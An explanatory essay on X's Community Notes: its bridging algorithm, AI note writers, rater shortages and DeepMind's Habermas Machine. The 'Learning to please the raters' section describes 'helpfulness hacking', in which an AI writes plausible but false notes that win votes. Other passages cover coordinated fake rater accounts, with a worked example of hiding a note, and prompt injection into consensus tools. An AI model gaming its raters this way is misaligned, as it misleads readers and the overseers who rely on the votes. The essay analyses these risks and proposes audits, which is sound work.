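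Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of 0, and 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of +1 and the other twenty have −1.

| | Approval among the 80 | Approval among the 20 | Overall approval | iₙ | fₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 64 | 16 | 80% | 0.6 | 0 |

For note A, the model has to satisfy 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 1 for the larger side and 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 0 for the smaller one. Adding the two equations gives iₙ = 0.3. For note B, both sides average 0.8, so fₙ is 0 and iₙ is 0.6. Only B appears, although both notes have 80% approval. In this example, iₙ is the average of the two sides' approval rates minus 0.2, so the twenty people on the smaller side count as much as the eighty on the larger one.

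The real algorithm also pulls every note's score towards zero (regularisation), which keeps a few enthusiastic ratings from deciding the result. The pull is constant, so it matters less as ratings accumulate. If it multiplied the score by n/(n + 10), where n is the number of ratings, a note with the same approval as B would score 0.30 after 10 ratings and 0.55 after 100. A good note may therefore never appear if few people see it.

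### AI joins the writers

Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed in June 2025 that people and AI should both write notes for a shared pool, but only people should judge them. They argued that trust in the notes comes from who evaluates them rather than who drafts them. AI could cover far more posts, while people would still know more about breaking news, niche subjects and how readers will take a remark.

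X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, describes the rules. Any developer can apply to run a bot. The bot first submits 50 trial notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinion. It can then propose notes to the raters, who see each one labelled as AI-written. A bot can write one note per post, and each note must link to a source and fit within 280 characters.

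The bots choose from lists of posts that users seem to doubt. A user can request a note directly, but asking "@grok is this true?" also counts as a sign of doubt. A bot's daily quota depends on its hit rate,

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / all notes

where X leaves out some notes that too few people have rated. A bot with 100 notes, of which raters found 14 helpful and 4 unhelpful, has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20% it may submit 500.

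*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, counted 24 active AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. They wrote 31,464 notes, only 7.4% of the total. By June 2026, a single system, the Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved.

X itself runs the Community Writer. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that this was not clear until X's engineers published their paper that autumn. In September, six accounts running on the Community Writer wrote over 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all notes rated Helpful. The programme was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the platform, so DiResta concludes that X has regained much of the power it had given up.

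Miller and colleagues reply that users still decide which notes appear, and that the Community Writer follows the same rules as every other bot. The rules are the same, but the Community Writer uses Grok to search X and write its notes, and outsiders have to pay for the access that X's engineers get free.

### Added notes or replaced ones

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June 2026, 42% had only AI notes and 30% had only human notes.

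The same figures suggest that AI has also replaced some human notes. For every 100 Helpful notes a day before AI writers arrived, there were 186 a year later. If X's accounts wrote 55% of these, or about 102, then volunteers and other people's bots together wrote about 84. Volunteers therefore wrote at least 16% fewer Helpful notes a day than before.

AI may not have caused the whole decline. Truong and colleagues report that contributors were already quitting sooner before AI arrived. Of those who wrote their first note in early 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in late 2024. But Li and colleagues had warned that people might lose interest if AI wrote well-researched notes at scale. Miller and colleagues infer that when a post has only an AI note, volunteers saw no need for another. Some may have approved of the note, but others may have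 given up competing with a program that usually writes one first.

### What raters think of AI notes

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months. It published 1,614 notes. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, the AI's notes scored about 0.1 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was about the same among centrist and left-leaning raters but almost disappeared among right-leaning raters. However, 13% of the AI's notes reached Helpful status, against 18% of the human ones. The scoring model gives lower scores to notes with few ratings, and the typical AI note had 22 ratings while the typical human note had 51. X let bots write notes on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post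 had both kinds of note, the human one was usually older. When Li and Bakker recalculated the model's scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI's notes came out slightly ahead, at 0.21 to 0.18.

R Street Institute found a larger difference in favour of AI, with 18.0% of AI notes rated Helpful, compared with 8.9% of human notes. That lead may have disappeared as the volume of notes grew. DiResta puts the rate for X's own accounts at about 9%, including deleted notes, which is lower than the rate for some of the most prolific human writers. The studies cover different bots and count notes differently, so comparing them doesn't show that AI writers have become worse.

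In Li and Bakker's study, raters who had criticisms marked 37% of AI notes as unnecessary, against 26% of human notes. The AI often took jokes, satire and personal opinions literally and corrected them. It also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, because it lacked tools for detecting fakes. Raters thought it cited better sources and used more neutral language, and they marked its notes as incorrect about as often as human ones. Some human notes also relied on AI, with 2.6% citing Grok.

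All these comparisons measure what raters thought, which isn't the same as accuracy. A false note that convinces both sides counts as a success.

### Notes that arrive late

Truong and colleagues report that between 2021 and early 2025, a published note appeared on average 26 hours after someone wrote it. If a false claim about the hospital's closure spreads on Monday morning, a correction on Tuesday afternoon will miss most of its readers. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) describes a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, which found that notes reduce a post's spread but often come after its most viral stage. Musk responded by promising a direct message to everyone who had interacted with a post that later received a note.

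AI has made writing notes faster. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else both left a note on a post, the Community Writer's came first 60% of the time. It checks several lists of posts. On the largest list, a tenth of the posts appear within nine minutes of publication, but half take more than three hours because users have to show some doubt about a post before it is listed.

Writing notes faster doesn't make people rate them faster. R Street Institute found that, among notes that got a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. That study ended in March 2026, before X's bots dominated. Unless more people rate notes, or rate them sooner, AI can remove only the delay before voting.

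### Too few raters

A note generally needs at least ten ratings to become Helpful. In June 2026, more than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten. DiResta reports that 88% of all notes are waiting for more ratings, and that the share has barely changed in three years.

In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the algorithm failed to publish 1.3% of the notes that deserved publication when every rater judged every note. With a realistic number of ratings and a wider range of notes, it failed to publish more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest.

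X rations its volunteers' attention through the Community Writer, which predicts which posts could get a Helpful note, discards weak drafts and checks the ratings every minute. It can withdraw a poorly rated note after only three ratings. As a result, the Community Writer's notes receive 22% of all ratings and make up 52% of the Helpful notes.

But efficiency favours easy subjects. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta describes running her own AI note writer before the 2026 elections. When a false story spread that the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts. When she checked, about 2% had reached Helpful status, and her bot's note had five ratings.

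Her bot's notes on what causes body odour did better. She had started letting it write about health because it needed more approved notes to increase its output. But notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe, or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer, still met hostility. A rule meant to reward good notes pushed an election fact-checker towards subjects on which people already agree.

This results partly from the scoring model. If one side rejects every correction of a popular rumour, the correction stays hidden, like note A, however good its evidence. Professional fact-checkers can publish without the consent of the people they contradict, though those people may then ignore them.

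### Learning to please the raters

Li and colleagues wanted AI to learn from the votes, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A model would predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft, calculate the draft's score (iₙ) from those predictions, and use it as the reward in training. A draft that only one side liked would get a low reward.

X has built something similar. One of the Community Writer's two models is a version of Grok with extra training on what contributors have found helpful. Another version of Grok predicts whether raters will accept each draft. A third check compares the draft with the 100 most recent successes and 100 recent failures.

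This exposes the system to the problem that Højmark and colleagues studied in their work on graders, though here the grader is a crowd. Li and colleagues call it "helpfulness hacking". An AI could learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced whether or not they are true. As models improve, they could assemble plausible evidence for almost any claim, and volunteers who spend a minute on a note would struggle to spot the false ones.

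Blandness is a milder risk. Suppose one draft says that the health authority has postponed the hospital's closure and that the post's author left this out. Another says only that the authority has published new information about the hospital. The second may score higher because it offends nobody, but it doesn't tell readers that the closure has been postponed. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding AI for trying new approaches as well as for high scores.

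X's software also guards against mistakes that raters might like. One program compares pictures in a post with those on the pages a note cites, and rejects the note if they don't match. An independent test would be more informative. Each month, experts could check a random sample of approved AI notes without knowing who wrote them. If approval rose while accuracy fell, the AI would be learning to please raters instead of getting the facts right.

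### Fake raters

The rule that only people may rate notes does little if AI accounts can pass as people, though the known cases of organised voting involve humans. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote against a note on one of its claims. The note had already reached Helpful status but lost it within about a day. The investigation found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and another.

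A group of AI accounts wouldn't need subscribers. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, once about 12% of raters voted against every note they thought deserved to appear, all the good notes stayed hidden and only bad ones appeared. X's algorithm is designed to ignore raters who often disagree with the final verdict, but by then the dishonest raters were influencing those verdicts.

The worked example shows why an attacker might need even fewer accounts to affect a single note. Note A failed because none of the twenty people on the smaller side approved of it. Suppose an operator adds six accounts that have voted like that side for months, and all six approve of note A. The smaller side's approval rises from 0 to 6 out of 26, or 23%. This raises iₙ to about 0.42 and lowers fₙ below 0.5, so the note appears. Twenty such accounts could hide note B by voting against it, which would cut the smaller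 side's approval from 80% to 40%. The operator would need eighty accounts to do the same on the larger side.

These numbers ignore regularisation and X's defences, but the weakness comes from the design. The scoring model gives a small group as much say as a large one, which makes the small group an easy target. Li and colleagues therefore want platforms to verify that each rater is a separate person, limit any one account's influence and look for coordination. Proof of personhood would help more here than it does with posts, because votes are meaningful only if they come from different people.

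### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has tested a system in which AI writes all the options and people choose among them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science*. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought people could reach agreement by reasoning together as equals.

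A small group receives a political question, and each member privately writes an opinion. A language model uses these opinions to write several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to select the most promising. The members then rank the selected statements, and a voting rule combines their rankings to pick a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning statement, the AI drafts new versions, and the members rank again.

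The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the successful statements included dissenting views instead of simply repeating the majority's. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

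The human mediators were other participants, paid for writing statements that the group liked, so the study doesn't show that the AI would do better than a professional mediator. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief may endorse a statement that contains it.

In an earlier DeepMind experiment, reported in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker and colleagues (2022) secretly withheld some group members' opinions from the model. Those members were more likely to disagree with the statement it wrote. People can thus notice that a statement doesn't represent them, but they can't tell whether the AI ignored them or the rest of the group outweighed them.

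Later work found that participants can manipulate such systems too. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero et al., 2025) showed that text inserted among people's contributions could change the consensus statement a language model wrote. The researchers tested ordinary language models, not the Habermas Machine.

### The same idea in public

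In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok may then write a new version. This process resembles the Habermas Machine's cycle of drafts and criticisms. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions from the first three months, along with 211,850 pieces of feedback.

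The feedback improved the notes. Suggestions that corrected facts or added missing context were the most likely to be included in the next version. Notes improved most when someone, especially an active contributor, challenged their main claim. However, this finding is based on only 285 revisions for which De and colleagues could compare scores.

Collaborative notes still reached Helpful status less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone. The main obstacle was again a shortage of participants. Volunteers on X often won't read several drafts and write criticisms, as paid participants in an experiment will. The collaborative notes were also mostly on posts that had attracted no other notes, and these posts may have been harder to correct or less interesting.

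Grok also decides which suggestions to accept. It rarely adopted contributors' judgements about policy, such as whether a post needed a note. That may make the notes more neutral, but it leaves the AI to decide the kind of question that Li and Bakker found it handled worst.

### Choosing from an AI's list

Raters can keep any note from appearing, and their votes influence how X trains its AI writer. They can also nearly stop a bot, because its quota drops to two notes a day if they reject eight of its last ten notes that received a verdict. Users of Grok's public account have no comparable way to limit it. But X wrote the quota rule and can change it, along with the threshold and the formula.

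The raters also see only the drafts that the AI submits. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted about 40,000, of which about 3,600 reached Helpful status. Software discarded five out of six drafts by predicting what raters would like. The raters' taste therefore had some influence on the selection, but they never voted on the discarded drafts.

A vote can reject a bad option without revealing that a better one is missing. Suppose a town asks an AI to find common ground on charging cars to enter the centre. The AI offers five statements, which all favour a charge but differ in whom they exempt, and residents choose the one that exempts nurses. The town can truthfully report that residents chose the statement, even if most of them would have preferred no charge. The Habermas Machine gives some protection against this, because members write their opinions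 first and can criticise the result, but that protection depends on the AI representing their opinions fairly.

Community Notes has a stronger safeguard, since volunteers can write a note on any post, whatever the AI does. In June, 30% of the posts with a Helpful note had notes proposed only by people. As long as enough volunteers keep writing, AI won't supply all the notes that people choose from. The apparent fall in volunteers' output therefore matters for control, even if readers get more notes than before.

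The easiest way for X to abuse its position would be to keep notes from being written. If it set the Community Writer to avoid posts by Musk or his allies, raters would see fewer notes but would have no slanted note to reject. The shortage wouldn't prove interference, because a system that favors notes that raters will easily agree on would avoid many political posts anyway.

Outsiders can do some checking, because X has released the Community Writer's code and instructions and publishes its scoring algorithm and the data behind it. An auditor could take posts by Musk's allies and by his opponents that drew similar numbers of requests, and compare how often X's bots wrote about each group. The test would be much stronger with the discarded drafts, which would show whether the AI had overlooked a false claim or had written a correction that its own filters rejected.
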